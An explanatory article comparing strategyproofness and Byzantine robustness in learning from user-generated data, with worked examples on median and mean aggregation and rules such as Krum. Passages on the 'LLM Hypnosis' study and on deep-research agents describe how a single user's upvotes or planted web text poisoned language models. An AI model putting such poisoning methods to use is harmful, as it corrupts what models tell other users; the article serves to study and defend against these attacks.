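# Strategyproofness in Learning from User-Generated Data, and How It Differs from Byzantine Robustness

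## What does it mean for a learner to be strategyproof or Byzantine-robust?

Many machine-learning systems learn from data that their users supply. A video site trains its recommender on ratings and complaints. A company tunes a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of answers. In federated learning, each phone or hospital computes an update to a shared model from data it keeps locally, and a central server combines the updates. The resulting model often affects the people who supply the data, so some of them have a reason to distort what they supply, and a few may simply want to damage the model.

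Strategyproofness and Byzantine robustness are properties of a learner, the procedure that turns everyone's data into a model. A strategyproof learner gives no user a better result for misreporting than for answering honestly. A Byzantine-robust learner keeps its error within bounds even when a limited number of users send it arbitrary data. The two properties come from different fields and rest on different assumptions about who the users are, but they are easy to confuse, partly because one simple rule, the median, does well on both.

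A user, also called a voter, agent, client or labeler in some papers, is anyone whose data the learner trains on. A user's report is the data they give the learner, whether honest or not. It may be a number, a list of numbers, labelled examples or a set of comparisons. A user's preferred model is the one they want the learner to end up with. The aggregation rule is the function that turns all the reports into one result.

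### Five users and one setting

Suppose a platform has a content filter with a single strictness setting, which can be any number, and five users whose ideal settings are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. Each user's preferred model is their ideal setting. Each user reports a number, and the learner chooses one setting for all of them.

The obvious aggregation rule is the mean. If everyone is honest, the reports add up to 25 and the filter is set to 5, which is far too lax for the user who wants 9. The other four reports add up to 16, so this user can get any setting t by reporting 5t − 16, which means reporting 29 to get 9. The other users can do the same. If the user who wants 2 notices the 29 and reports −33, the mean drops to 2, and the user who wants 9 now has to report 64. The two users can keep adjusting their reports this way indefinitely.

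The learner could instead use the median, the middle report after sorting. With honest reports, it is also 5. The table shows what the user who wants 9 can do under each rule while the other four keep reporting 2, 3, 5 and 6.

| Report from the user who wants 9 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (honest) | 5 | 5 |
| 29 | 9 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,003.2 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 3 |

The user who wants 9 can't move the median above 5 with any report. The other four reports have 3 and 5 as their middle pair, so the median is the fifth report if it falls between 3 and 5, 3 if it is lower, and 5 if it is higher. Honestly reporting 9 therefore gives 5, the closest setting to 9 that this user can reach. The other users can't gain by misreporting either. The users who want 2 and 3 can each reach only settings from 5 to 6, the user who wants 6 can reach only settings from 3 to 5, and the user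 who wants 5 already has it.

*A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) proves that, for someone with one ideal value, the best point in an interval is the median of the interval's two ends and that ideal. For the user who wants 9, this is the median of 3, 5 and 9, which is 5. The median rule therefore picks the setting that each user would have picked from those within reach.

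All of this assumes that each user has single-peaked preferences, meaning that the user has one ideal value and likes a result less the further it is from that ideal on either side. Preferences need not be symmetric, so a user whose ideal is 5 may mind a setting of 6 more than a setting of 2. The assumption fails for someone who wants a strict filter at 9 but would otherwise rather have hardly any filter than a moderate one. That person prefers 3 to 5, and reporting 0 instead of 9 moves the median from 5 to 3, so they gain by lying.

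The example has an odd number of users because, with an even number, the median is commonly taken to be the midpoint of the two middle reports, and a user can then gain by misreporting. If four users want 3, 5, 6 and 9, truthful reports give 5.5, but the user who wants 6 can report 7 and move the result to 6. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) points out this flaw with two users and credits the economist Hervé Moulin with the fix, which is to add a fictitious user with a fixed report so that the total is odd. Always taking the lower of the two middle reports also fixes the flaw.

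### The definition, and a way to measure the shortfall

A learner is strategyproof if reporting honestly is at least as good for each user as any other report, whatever the other users report. Game theorists call such a report a dominant strategy.

The last condition is important because it means users do not have to predict each other's reports. The user who wanted 9 had to know that the other reports added up to 16 to work out that a lie of 29 would achieve it. Under the median, the user can report 9 without guessing what the others will do or whether they are honest, and will never regret it. A strategyproof learner's guarantee therefore does not require an honest majority, and it holds even if every user is self-interested.

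Exact strategyproofness is a yes-or-no matter, and plenty of useful rules fail it. To say by how much they fail, El-Mhamdi and colleagues use a number α (alpha), which is zero or more. A rule is α-strategyproof if

distance(result if honest, target) ≤ (1 + α) × distance(result if misreporting, target)

for every target, every misreport and every combination of reports from the other users. The target is the user's preferred model. In words: if the user reports honestly, the result lands at most (1 + α) times as far from what they want as it would after the best lie available to them. Take α = 0.25 and a user whose honest report leaves the result 4 units from their target. No lie can then bring it closer than 3.2 units, since 4 divided by 1.25 is 3.2. With α = 0 lying gains nothing, and the rule is strategyproof outright. When a report is a list of many numbers instead of one, the same inequality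 applies with straight-line distance between the lists.

The mean fails for every α. When the user who wants 9 reports honestly, the result is 4 away from 9, but reporting 29 reduces that distance to 0, and no multiple of 0 is as large as 4. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the extreme case "arbitrarily manipulable", meaning that a single user can produce any result by choosing the right report, whatever the others have reported.

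Limiting reports, for instance to the range from 0 to 10, does not make the mean strategyproof. The user who wants 9 does gain less, because they can now move the result only from 5 to 5.2. But the definition covers every possible user. Suppose we replace the user who wants 6 with one who wants 5.8. If the new user reports honestly, the mean is 4.96, and if they report 10, it is exactly 5.8. The distance after the lie is again 0, so still no α works.

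Because the measure is a ratio, it can be infinite even when the stakes are small, as that case shows. A user who moves the result from very slightly off target to exactly on target improves it by an infinite factor but gains almost nothing. So a theorem that some rule is not α-strategyproof for any α establishes that the factor is unbounded in the worst case, not that ordinary users have much to gain. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies strategyproofness to the people who compare a language model's answers. It defines another relaxation, "ε-strategyproof", which leaves these labelers a limited incentive to misreport.

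### Byzantine users

A Byzantine user may report anything, including whatever is worst for the learner. The definition doesn't depend on what the user wants, so it covers broken sensors and buggy software as well as saboteurs.

The name comes from a story. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, imagined several divisions of an army camped around an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must settle on a common plan, but some of them are traitors, who "may do anything they wish". The story stood for a computer system in which some components have failed and send conflicting information to the others. (Lamport later recalled that the generals were Albanian at first, until a colleague pointed out that there were Albanians who might read the paper.)

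In their 1982 paper, Lamport and colleagues require that all loyal generals decide on the same plan, and that a small number of traitors cannot make them adopt a bad one. Most of the paper deals with the first condition, which is hard to meet because a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. With plain spoken messages, the problem can be solved only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. A learner with one trustworthy central server avoids this difficulty because all reports go to the same place, so it is mostly the second condition that carries over to machine learning. Lamport and colleagues leave that condition informal, noting that a bad plan is hard to define precisely, and suggest that each general combine the reported opinions by a robust method such as a majority vote. A few traitors can then change the decision only if the loyal generals were almost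 evenly split, in which case neither decision would have been a bad one.

In the model of *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025), the server sends out the current parameters and each honest user sends back a gradient, a list of numbers describing how the error on that user's data changes with each parameter. Byzantine users may send any list of numbers instead, know everything about the system, and can work together. The core guarantee of a robust learner is informal. If f of the N updates may be corrupt, the combined update should be "faithful to the N-f honest updates", in the words of *ProDiGy* (2025), which assumes that f is less than half of N.

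The content filter example shows why such a limit is needed. Suppose the users who want 2, 3 and 5 are honest and the other two are Byzantine. The median of the honest users' values alone is 3. If both Byzantine users report a million, the median of all five is 5, and if both report minus a million, it is 2. These are the most extreme results they can cause, so the median always stays within the range of values the honest users want. If a third user is also Byzantine, the three together can set the median to any value they like. Under the mean, a single Byzantine user can do the same.

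A strategic user chooses the report that brings the result closest to their preferred model. Under the median, a strategic user who wants 9 has no reason to report 0, because that would move the filter from 5 down to 3. A Byzantine user may well report 0 anyway. Strategyproofness only guarantees that the user gains nothing by sending that report, while Byzantine robustness limits how far it can move the result. Even with that limit, every user could still have a small, steady reason to lie.

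The two properties also judge the outcome against different reference points. A test for strategyproofness compares how close the outcome is to a user's target when that user lies and when they tell the truth. A test for Byzantine robustness measures how close the outcome is to what the honest users would have produced, or to the best model for them, regardless of what the Byzantine users want.

### Where the two ideas come from

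Strategyproofness developed as an idea in voting theory and in mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that self-interested people bring about a good outcome. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a conjecture that no significant voting system without an element of chance can rule out strategic voting. One way to avoid this result is to restrict the preferences voters can have. According to Weymark, Black had already argued in 1948 that majority rule among an odd number of people with single-peaked preferences selects the median of their ideals and is strategyproof. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied schemes in which each voter reports only their ideal, as in the example of the five users and their filter.

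Byzantine robustness combines work on the Byzantine generals' problem in distributed computing with robust statistics, which studies estimates that a few bad data points cannot ruin. In statistics, an estimate breaks down once corrupted data can move it arbitrarily far. El-Mhamdi and colleagues treat resistance to breakdown, "Byzantine resilience" and resistance to arbitrary manipulation by a group as names from three fields for much the same property.

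The two traditions overlapped as early as 1907, when the statistician Francis Galton asked how a jury should fix damages, or a committee a sum of money, when each member has a different figure in mind. Pearson's biography, in its chapter *Statistical Investigations*, quotes his objection that the average gives voting power to "cranks" in "proportion to their crankiness". The mean in the filter example has this flaw, since each extra unit of exaggeration moves the result by a fifth of a unit, without limit. Galton recommended the median, because a majority of the voters would think any other figure too high or too low. *Galton's Two Papers on Voting as Robust Estimation* (Levy and Peart, 2002) reprints his two notes as a discussion of how voting relates to robust estimation. Galton had no need to distinguish cranks who were scheming from those who were foolish, because the difference matters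 little to the median.

According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, research on Byzantine learning addresses only the resilience of training and usually assumes that most users are honest. They instead assume that any user may try to pull the result towards a personal target, which they consider more realistic for content moderation and recommendation. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It studies how the choice of rules, metrics and audits changes users' incentives to manipulate or cooperate, even when training itself is running well, and offers no new defence against malicious updates.

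## Why is it a safety problem if users gain by misreporting?

Moving a content filter by half a point does little harm. Misreporting becomes a safety problem when many users do it and the learner carries their false data over to people and questions they never had in mind. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproof Learning*, argue along these lines about recommenders, chatbots and autocompletion. Laid out in steps, their argument is:

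1. A learner generalises its training data, applying the patterns it finds there to new cases.
2. Many users care what the model says or recommends to other people.
3. If misreporting pulls the model towards what these users want, many of them will misreport.
4. The model will then generalise false data, with consequences for everyone who relies on it.

The first premise nearly describes the purpose of machine learning, although only an experiment can show how far a particular falsehood spreads through a particular model. The second, that users care what models tell other people, is an empirical claim that is easy to believe. Farhadkhani and colleagues cite an estimate that recommendations account for two-thirds of YouTube views, which gives companies, politicians and activists a strong interest in them. It is much harder to establish that many users would misreport if they benefited, which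 is also an empirical claim.

The conclusion also depends on the learner being unable to detect false data. The learner can sometimes detect false reports of facts by checking one source against another, but it has nothing to check a reported preference against. If a user asks for a filter setting of 10, nobody else can tell that they would actually prefer 6.

Farhadkhani and colleagues give the example of anti-vaccine groups that fill text datasets with claims that vaccines kill. A language model trained on that text becomes more likely to repeat the claim to people who have never come across the groups.

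### Knowing who sent the data

Some fabricated reports come from fake accounts. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that Facebook reportedly removed 15 billion of them within two years. They conclude that, on platforms that attract many malicious actors, a learner should train only on signed data, meaning data that provably come from a known user. Without signatures, one person can pose as ten thousand users, so a rule that limits each user's influence does little to limit that person's.

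They regard signing as necessary for safety but not sufficient. A signature proves who sent a report, but not that the report is honest. A real, identified person can still want a model to favour their employer or their party. In the filter example, even if the platform knew all five users by name, the user who wants 9 would have the same reason to report 29.

Farhadkhani and colleagues judge that signatures are necessary on large open platforms, but they don't prove it. A learner with a few users who all know each other might manage without them.

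### When every user is strategic

The earlier example of five users, whose ideal filter settings are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, shows what misreporting does to the data. Suppose the platform takes the mean but accepts only reports from 0 to 10. All five users start by reporting honestly, then take turns switching to the report that brings the mean as close as possible to their own ideal.

| Turn | Who changes their report | New report | Mean afterwards |
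|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nobody | all honest | 5 |
| 1 | user who wants 9 | 10 | 5.2 |
| 2 | user who wants 2 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 3 | user who wants 3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 4 | user who wants 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | user who wants 6 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 6 | user who wants 5 | 5 | 5 |

After the sixth turn, the reports are 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, and nobody can do better by changing only their own report. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. The users who want 2 and 3 would like a lower mean but can't report less than 0, and the users who want 6 and 9 would like a higher one but can't report more than 10. The user who wants 5 gets it with an honest report, but only because the other four reports average exactly 5. If their ideal had been 4.5, they would have had to report 2.5 to get it.

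The outcome does not depend on the order of the turns. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, prove that the mean, weighted or unweighted, always has an equilibrium when reports have limits. If all users want different values, at most one user in equilibrium reports a value between the limits, and that user gets exactly their ideal. Users can reach such an equilibrium without knowing each other's ideals, by repeatedly responding to the latest reports. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, credit Renault and Trannoy with showing that there is only one equilibrium when users with different ideals report a single number.

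The mean ends at 5, as it was when everyone was honest, so a platform that looked only at its filter setting would notice nothing wrong. But the reports are now a poor guide to what anyone wants. Five users who nearly agree, with ideals of 4.8, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2, would end up sending the same numbers, so the platform can't tell a mild difference of opinion from a deep split.

Suppose the platform also gives each user a filter of their own, set to the number they reported. The user who wants 6 gets 10, and the user who wants 3 gets 0. The distances between what the five users want and what they get add up to 10, which is no better than giving everyone the shared setting of 5. With honest reports, the total would have been 0. (Users who knew about the personal filters would have had a reason to exaggerate less, so the problem is worst when a platform reuses data in a way that its users did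 not foresee.)

Under the median, each user does best by reporting honestly, so the platform can expect to receive 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9. It arrives at the same shared setting and can reuse the data.

Removing unusual reports would not fix the mean. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that discarding outliers is justified only when most users are honest. Here, four of the five users exaggerate, so exaggerated reports are the norm.

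The mean is still widely used. Li and colleagues mention paper reviews, student evaluations of teaching and pooled risk estimates from experts. They add that people often choose the mean knowingly, because it does better by some measures of welfare and is easier to explain to the public.

### Attempts to steer trained systems

People were gaming algorithms well before chatbots became common. Farhadkhani and colleagues list fake reviews, automated harassment and astroturfing (making an organised campaign look like spontaneous public support). This history is good evidence that some people have a motive to manipulate algorithms and will put effort into it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary users with one account each, and a count of removed accounts does not measure how many of them changed what an algorithm recommended.

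Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether one ordinary user could change a language model for everyone. Some companies train their models partly on users' upvotes and downvotes. This looks fairly safe, because one person's votes should have little effect among everyone else's, and users can vote only on text the model produced. The simulated attacker, who had no other access, got the model to produce a false statement some of the time and upvoted it whenever it appeared. The researchers then trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on these votes mixed with ordinary feedback from a public dataset.

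In the main tests, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. One target was an invented animal. The model chose the false description of it in 5% of multiple-choice tests before the attack and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For fake financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a test of general ability barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would probably have missed these increases.

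Adding more honest feedback did little to weaken the attack. With 100 of the attacker's examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, although it still wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. With training sets of up to 5,000 examples, it went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary test where the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, false statements appeared in 16% of its answers. With direct preference optimisation, another common training method, the multiple-choice figure was only 11%. Hillel and colleagues used small open models and simulated feedback, and could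 not test any safeguards that commercial systems have.

The experiment shows that users can gain by misreporting. One determined person could cast a few hundred votes, and signing the data would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker is a genuine user who follows the rules of the feedback form. The experiment does not show how many people would make the effort.

Another kind of attack plants text where a deployed system will read it, without interfering with training. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that search the web and write reports with cited sources. The researchers altered the search results the agents received, without changing the live web. When an agent received a result with as few as 13 added words, between 38% and 51% of its reports mentioned what those words promoted. After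 an early version of the paper became public, several online communities reported that people had targeted them with content meant to manipulate AI answers, and they changed their moderation in response.

These communities' reports are evidence that real people try to steer AI systems, and Zhang and colleagues describe the commercial motives for doing so. But the planted text doesn't change the model. If moderators delete the text, later searches no longer find it, whereas a model trained on false votes keeps the change until someone retrains it. A strategyproof learner would not protect against planted text, because the manipulation happens after training.

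### How often do users misreport on purpose?

The premise that many users will misreport if they gain by it has the least direct evidence. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that most work on strategyproofness is purely theoretical, because a fair test requires finding the best possible attack on a system, which is often computationally infeasible.

The closest evidence comes from experiments on voting. These are relevant because, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) argues, many machine-learning systems already combine people's preferences into collective decisions, often without their designers thinking of them as voting rules. The review lists robustness to strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

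In a laboratory experiment, Puppe and Rollmann put 120 participants into groups of five and asked each group to divide 100 units of money among three projects. Each participant had an assigned ideal division and earned more the closer the group's result came to it. Half of the groups used the mean, and the other half used the median for each project, rescaled so that the three numbers added up to 100.

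Under the mean, participants tended to vote for extreme divisions when the best lie was easy to see, and less so when it was harder to work out. None of the 288 results under the mean matched what honest voting would have produced. The groups that used the median were more honest, but only 39 of their 288 results matched the honest outcome. In some rounds, a participant could not gain by lying as long as the others were honest, but many still did not vote for their ideal.

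The rescaling step lets participants gain from some lies, but these lies are hard to find. In one case, a participant's ideal was 20, 20 and 60. If everyone had voted honestly, the result would have been 12.5, 12.5 and 75. By voting for 35, 35 and 30, this participant could have obtained exactly their ideal. No participant managed to exploit such an opportunity.

So people did lie when lying was easy and profitable, as the premise predicts, but a rule can also be manipulable in theory without much successful manipulation in practice. Under the median, many participants misreported even though they had nothing to gain. This is a bigger problem for strategyproof learning, whose appeal is that users like these will be honest. Their false votes may not change the median, but they still spoil the data for other uses.

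People seem to misreport less outside the laboratory. In *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, Puppe and Rollmann (2022) invited 510 students to vote on real donations. Each group of 17 could divide 100 euros between a bike workshop and a campus garden. Half of the groups used the mean of their votes and half used the median. The researchers expected votes to be more spread out under the mean, but found no significant difference between the rules. They concluded that strategic behaviour was "much less prevalent in the field" than laboratory results had suggested. However, the students had little at stake and did not know what the others in their group wanted. A seller whose income depends on a recommender has a much stronger reason to work out which false report would help most.

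Some bad reports are merely careless. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) considers chat users whom a company occasionally asks to choose the better of two answers. These users have no particular reason to choose carefully, and the company can't easily test them with questions whose answers it knows, because the users write the questions.

Cai and Li give each user an attentiveness score η between 0 and 1. If a share p of all people would prefer answer A to answer B, a user chooses A with probability ½ + η(p − ½). With p = 0.8, a user chooses A 80% of the time if η = 1, 65% if η = 0.5, and 50% if η = 0. To estimate η, the company has a stronger and a weaker model write the two answers and observes how often each user prefers the stronger model's.

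Dropping the least attentive fifth of users improved the trained model in Cai and Li's tests. But the tests used simulated users, so they don't measure how many real users are careless. The method would also tend to miss a strategic user who chooses carefully on most topics and lies about one. Random choices only weaken the signal in the data, whereas strategic reports push the model in a particular direction, and collecting more of them does not cancel the push.

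None of these studies measured what share of a live system's users misreport in order to steer it, and the evidence is thin. The safety argument can hold even if few do, because a few people with strong motives can do damage if the learner lets one user move the result a long way. But Byzantine robustness can also protect a learner against a few liars. The case for strategyproofness in particular rests on situations where most users exaggerate and no honest majority can outvote them, and nobody has yet shown how common those are.

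## What does Byzantine robustness promise, and what does it assume?

When only a few users send false data, a learner can limit the damage without knowing who they are or what they want. How well this works depends on how many users send false data and how much the honest users differ from one another.

### How one user takes over an average

Training with many users usually runs in rounds. The server sends out the current parameters, and each user replies with a gradient or, if Byzantine, with any list of numbers. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) analyses the basic version, in which the server uses its aggregation rule to combine all the reports into one gradient, then moves the parameters a small step against this gradient to reduce the error.

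The server's main defence is the aggregation rule. Most systems averaged what users sent until Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that averaging lets a single Byzantine user produce any result. The attacker makes the same calculation as the user who wanted a filter setting of 9 and reported 29, once for every parameter. Weighting the users differently doesn't help unless the attacker's weight is zero, and the server doesn't know which user is the attacker. The attacker can repeat the attack in every round, so training may never converge.

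Users who hand over raw data have less direct control than users who send gradients, though they can often do similar harm.

### The modern definition

Allouah and colleagues also introduced the definition that most recent work uses. Suppose at most f of the n users are Byzantine. An aggregation rule is (f, κ)-robust, where κ is the Greek letter kappa, if for all possible reports and for every set S of n − f users

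(distance from the result to the average of S)² ≤ κ × (variance within S)

The variance is the average squared distance between the reports in S and their own average. A smaller κ means a stronger guarantee.

If five users report 2, 3, 5, 6 and 1,000, with f = 1 and the last user Byzantine, the median is 5. The honest reports average 4, with variance (4 + 1 + 1 + 4) / 4 = 2.5. The median is 1 away from the honest average, so the squared error is 1, and κ must be at least 1 / 2.5 = 0.4. The mean of all five reports is 203.2, which would require a κ of almost 16,000. Since the attacker can increase this error without limit by reporting a larger number, no finite κ works for the mean.

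The definition covers every set S because the server can't tell which users are honest. In this example, the other possible sets all include the report of 1,000, so their variance is very large and they require a κ of only about 0.33. Other reports require a larger κ for the median. If two honest users report 0, two report 1 and the Byzantine user also reports 1, the median is 1 and the honest average is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. The honest variance is also 0.25, so the median needs a κ of at least 1.

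A rule that satisfies the definition for one κ also satisfies it for every larger κ, which makes published values hard to compare. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) therefore define a rule's robustness coefficient as the smallest κ that works. They found that some guarantees earlier authors had called tight were loose.

### Why the honest users must be a majority

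No rule can have a κ below f / (n − 2f). For example, suppose one of five users is Byzantine, and four users report 0 while one reports 1. If the Byzantine user reported the 1, the honest users agree exactly, their variance is zero, and the rule has to return 0. But the Byzantine user may have reported one of the zeros instead. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so the rule has to return 0 again. The honest reports are now 0, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The squared error is 0.0625, a third of the variance, so κ must be at least 1/3, which is f / (n − 2f) for n = 5 and f = 1.

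With 100 users, the lowest possible κ is 0.125 if 10 are Byzantine, 2 if 40 are, and 24.5 if 49 are. With 50 Byzantine users, there is no guarantee. If half the users report 0 and the other half report a million, either half could be the honest one, so a rule would have to return both numbers to guarantee a correct answer.

So an honest majority is the bare minimum, and a slim one gives a very weak guarantee.

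### How the main rules work

The trimmed mean sorts the values for each parameter, removes the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the rest. (Whether users can still gain by lying to it is a separate question.)

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one user's report. It scores each report by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and returns the report with the lowest score. An attacker's report that is far from all the others therefore gets a high score. The original proof requires n > 2f + 2. MultiKrum uses the same scores but averages several of the lowest-scoring reports.

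Nearest-neighbour mixing, from Allouah and colleagues, replaces each report with the average of the n − f reports closest to it, including itself. The server then applies a robust rule, such as the median or Krum, to these averages.

The table shows what the rules return when the honest users report 2, 3, 5 and 6, which average 4, and the Byzantine user reports either 1,000 or 7. MultiKrum averages the best four reports.

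| Rule | Byzantine user reports 1,000 | Byzantine user reports 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 203.2 | 4.6 |
| Median | 5 | 5 |
| Trimmed mean | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Krum | 3 (tied with 5) | 6 |
| MultiKrum | 4 | 5.25 |
| Mixing, then median | 4 | 5.25 |

MultiKrum and mixing recover the honest average exactly against the report of 1,000. The report of 7 does them more harm because it looks plausible. MultiKrum keeps it and discards the report of the honest user who wants 2. The plain mean comes closest to 4 in the column for 7, so a test against a single attack is little evidence that a defence works.

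Another weakness of Krum is that it returns one user's report, so its output reflects whatever is peculiar about that user, even when there are very few attackers. Under the formulas in Bareilles and colleagues, Krum's coefficient is between 1.2 and 6.6 for 100 users of whom 10 are Byzantine. MultiKrum, averaging 90 reports, has a coefficient between 0.5 and 2.6 in the same setting. Engineers had long preferred MultiKrum because it did better in tests, but this 2026 paper gives the first proof that it is robust.

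Mixing turns a rule with coefficient κ into one with a coefficient of at most 8f(κ + 1) / (n − f). For the coordinate-wise median with one Byzantine user in 100, this lowers the upper bound on the coefficient from about 4.1 to 0.4. With ten Byzantine users, the bound rises slightly, from about 5.1 to 5.4, although the actual performance may be better than either bound suggests.

Allouah and colleagues' experiments suggest that it is. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 17 users, four of them Byzantine, and gave the honest users very different data. Under the worst of five attacks, mixing raised the accuracy of the coordinate-wise median from 19% to 75%, and that of Krum from 10%, which is no better than guessing, to 70%. Ordinary training without attackers reached 98%, so even the best defences lost a lot of accuracy.

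### The error that more training cannot remove

Honest users' gradients differ because their data differ. Allouah and colleagues write G² for a limit on this heterogeneity, the average squared distance between an honest user's gradient and the honest average. They prove that, with an (f, κ)-robust rule, the error after T rounds is at most

4κG² + C / T

where C depends on the starting point and on how smooth the training objective is. The error is the squared length of the honest users' average gradient, which is zero when no small change to the parameters would help them on average.

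With κ = 1, G² = 0.1 and C = 40, the limit is 0.8 after 100 rounds, 0.44 after 1,000 and 0.404 after 10,000. It stays above 0.4 however long training runs. A better algorithm can shrink the part that remains but can't eliminate it, because no algorithm can guarantee an error below some constant times (f / n) × G². Rules that use nearest-neighbour mixing achieve this order of magnitude.

This is because, as with the four zeros and the one, an honest user with unusual data looks just like an attacker. The more honest users differ, the further an attacker's data can be from the rest without standing out.

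If all the honest users draw their data from the same source, the problem mostly goes away. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses training with the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean in that setting. For the trimmed mean, the error due to attackers is proportional to their share of the users divided by the square root of the amount of data each user holds, so it halves if every user collects four times as much data.

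In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue that the people who supply text to language models don't fit the assumption that honest users' data differ only by chance. For example, users would complete "vaccines are" in different ways and disagree about the greatest tennis player of all time. Collecting more data from each user would remove the differences due to small samples, but not these disagreements.

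Their lower bound comes from two scenarios. Suppose 100 users report numbers between −1 and 1, and 10 of them are Byzantine. The server receives 90 reports of −1 and 10 of 1. If the 10 users who reported 1 are Byzantine, the honest average is −1. If 10 of the users who reported −1 are Byzantine, the honest reports are 80 of −1 and 10 of 1, which average about −0.78. These averages are about 0.22 apart, so any answer the server gives is off by at least 0.11 in one of the scenarios.

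They then apply the bound to a model with 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, and calculate that no method can guarantee a squared distance of less than a million from the honest average. That distance is small relative to the users' vectors, whose size they assume grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Spread evenly, the error would move each parameter by about 0.001 on a scale where typical values are around 1. It could still be serious if an attacker concentrated it where it changed what the model says about vaccines. The theorem only bounds the distance, and experiments are needed to determine how much harm a given distance does. The theorem supports the claim that there is a tradeoff between accuracy and security when users disagree, but not the stronger claim of "impossible safety" in the title.

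El-Mhamdi and colleagues also doubt the assumption of an honest majority. Generative AI makes fake accounts easier to run, so attackers may not stay a minority. And many authentic users post abuse and misinformation, which even a perfectly robust learner would average into its model.

### What if the outliers are a minority group?

Robust rules are often criticised for ignoring people who are merely unusual, and the definition requires this to some extent. If n − f users send exactly the same report, the variance of that group is zero, so every (f, κ)-robust rule must return that report, whatever the other f users send. Suppose 90 users want a filter setting of 5, 10 want a setting of 9, and the server allows for 10 attackers. The rule must return exactly 5, whereas the mean would be 5.4. Bareilles and colleagues consider this a basic requirement of any reasonable rule. That makes sense when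 the aim is to estimate an average, but it is harder to defend when the 10 users are the people whom a lax filter hurts.

A server that plans for a certain number of attackers may therefore ignore that many honest dissenters. It usually has to guess the number. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) analyzed the effects of a wrong guess in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*. Guessing too low can let attackers badly distort the result. If the server trims one report from each end but two of five users are Byzantine, the reports 2, 3, 5, 1,000 and 1,000 give a trimmed mean of 336. Guessing too high reduces accuracy even if nobody attacks, because κ can't be lower than g / (n − f − g), where g is the guess and f the true number. With 100 users and 5 attackers, the lowest possible κ is 0.06 for a guess of 5, 0.27 for a guess of 20 and 0.73 for a guess of 40.

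A robust rule need not discard whole reports. Mixing blends an unusual report with its neighbours', and clipping shortens a report that is too far from the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* addresses a related problem. Once a server has removed the suspected attackers, the remaining users may have few examples of some kinds, and weighting those users equally makes the model worse on such examples. The method learns a weight for each user together with the model's parameters. In the paper's tests, it beat earlier defences, particularly when honest users' data differed widely and many users were malicious. But it limits how many users can have a weight above zero, so it still leaves some out.

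These replies are convincing for a hospital that has unusual patients but wants the same accurate model as every other hospital, because better weighting can make use of its data. They are much less convincing for a minority that wants a different model, since a single shared model can't give both groups what they want and the guarantee only concerns the average.

### Can a robust rule tell good reports from bad ones?

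Raynal and Troncoso (2025), in *On the Conflict Between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, argue that robust rules can't remove the risk of manipulation without preventing users from learning from each other. They divide these rules into two families.

Rules in the first family, which includes MultiKrum, evaluate a report by its distance from some reference point. An attacker can stay just inside the accepted distance and push in the same direction every round, so the small shifts add up to a large one. A stricter limit slows the attacker and honest users by the same amount. To set the limit perfectly, a user would already have to know which updates lead to a good model, and would then have nothing to learn from other users.

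Rules in the second family test how a report changes the model's performance on data the user already holds. This test works well for users with plenty of good data, but users with poor data have the most to gain from collaborating and are the easiest to fool.

Raynal and Troncoso tested three distance-based defences (MultiKrum, clipping and a limit on the length of reports) with 20 users, two of whom were attackers trying to overwrite the model. When the honest users had different kinds of data, they learned nothing under any of the defences, while the attackers made steady progress. The honest users did learn when their data were similar, and the attack advanced more slowly.

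In another test, ten users trained a model to predict diabetes, again with two attackers. Under all three defences, the model learned to predict "no diabetes" for everyone. Its error rate settled at 32%, which equalled the best result in the study that the researchers were reproducing. The rate was that low only because most people in the test data did not have the disease.

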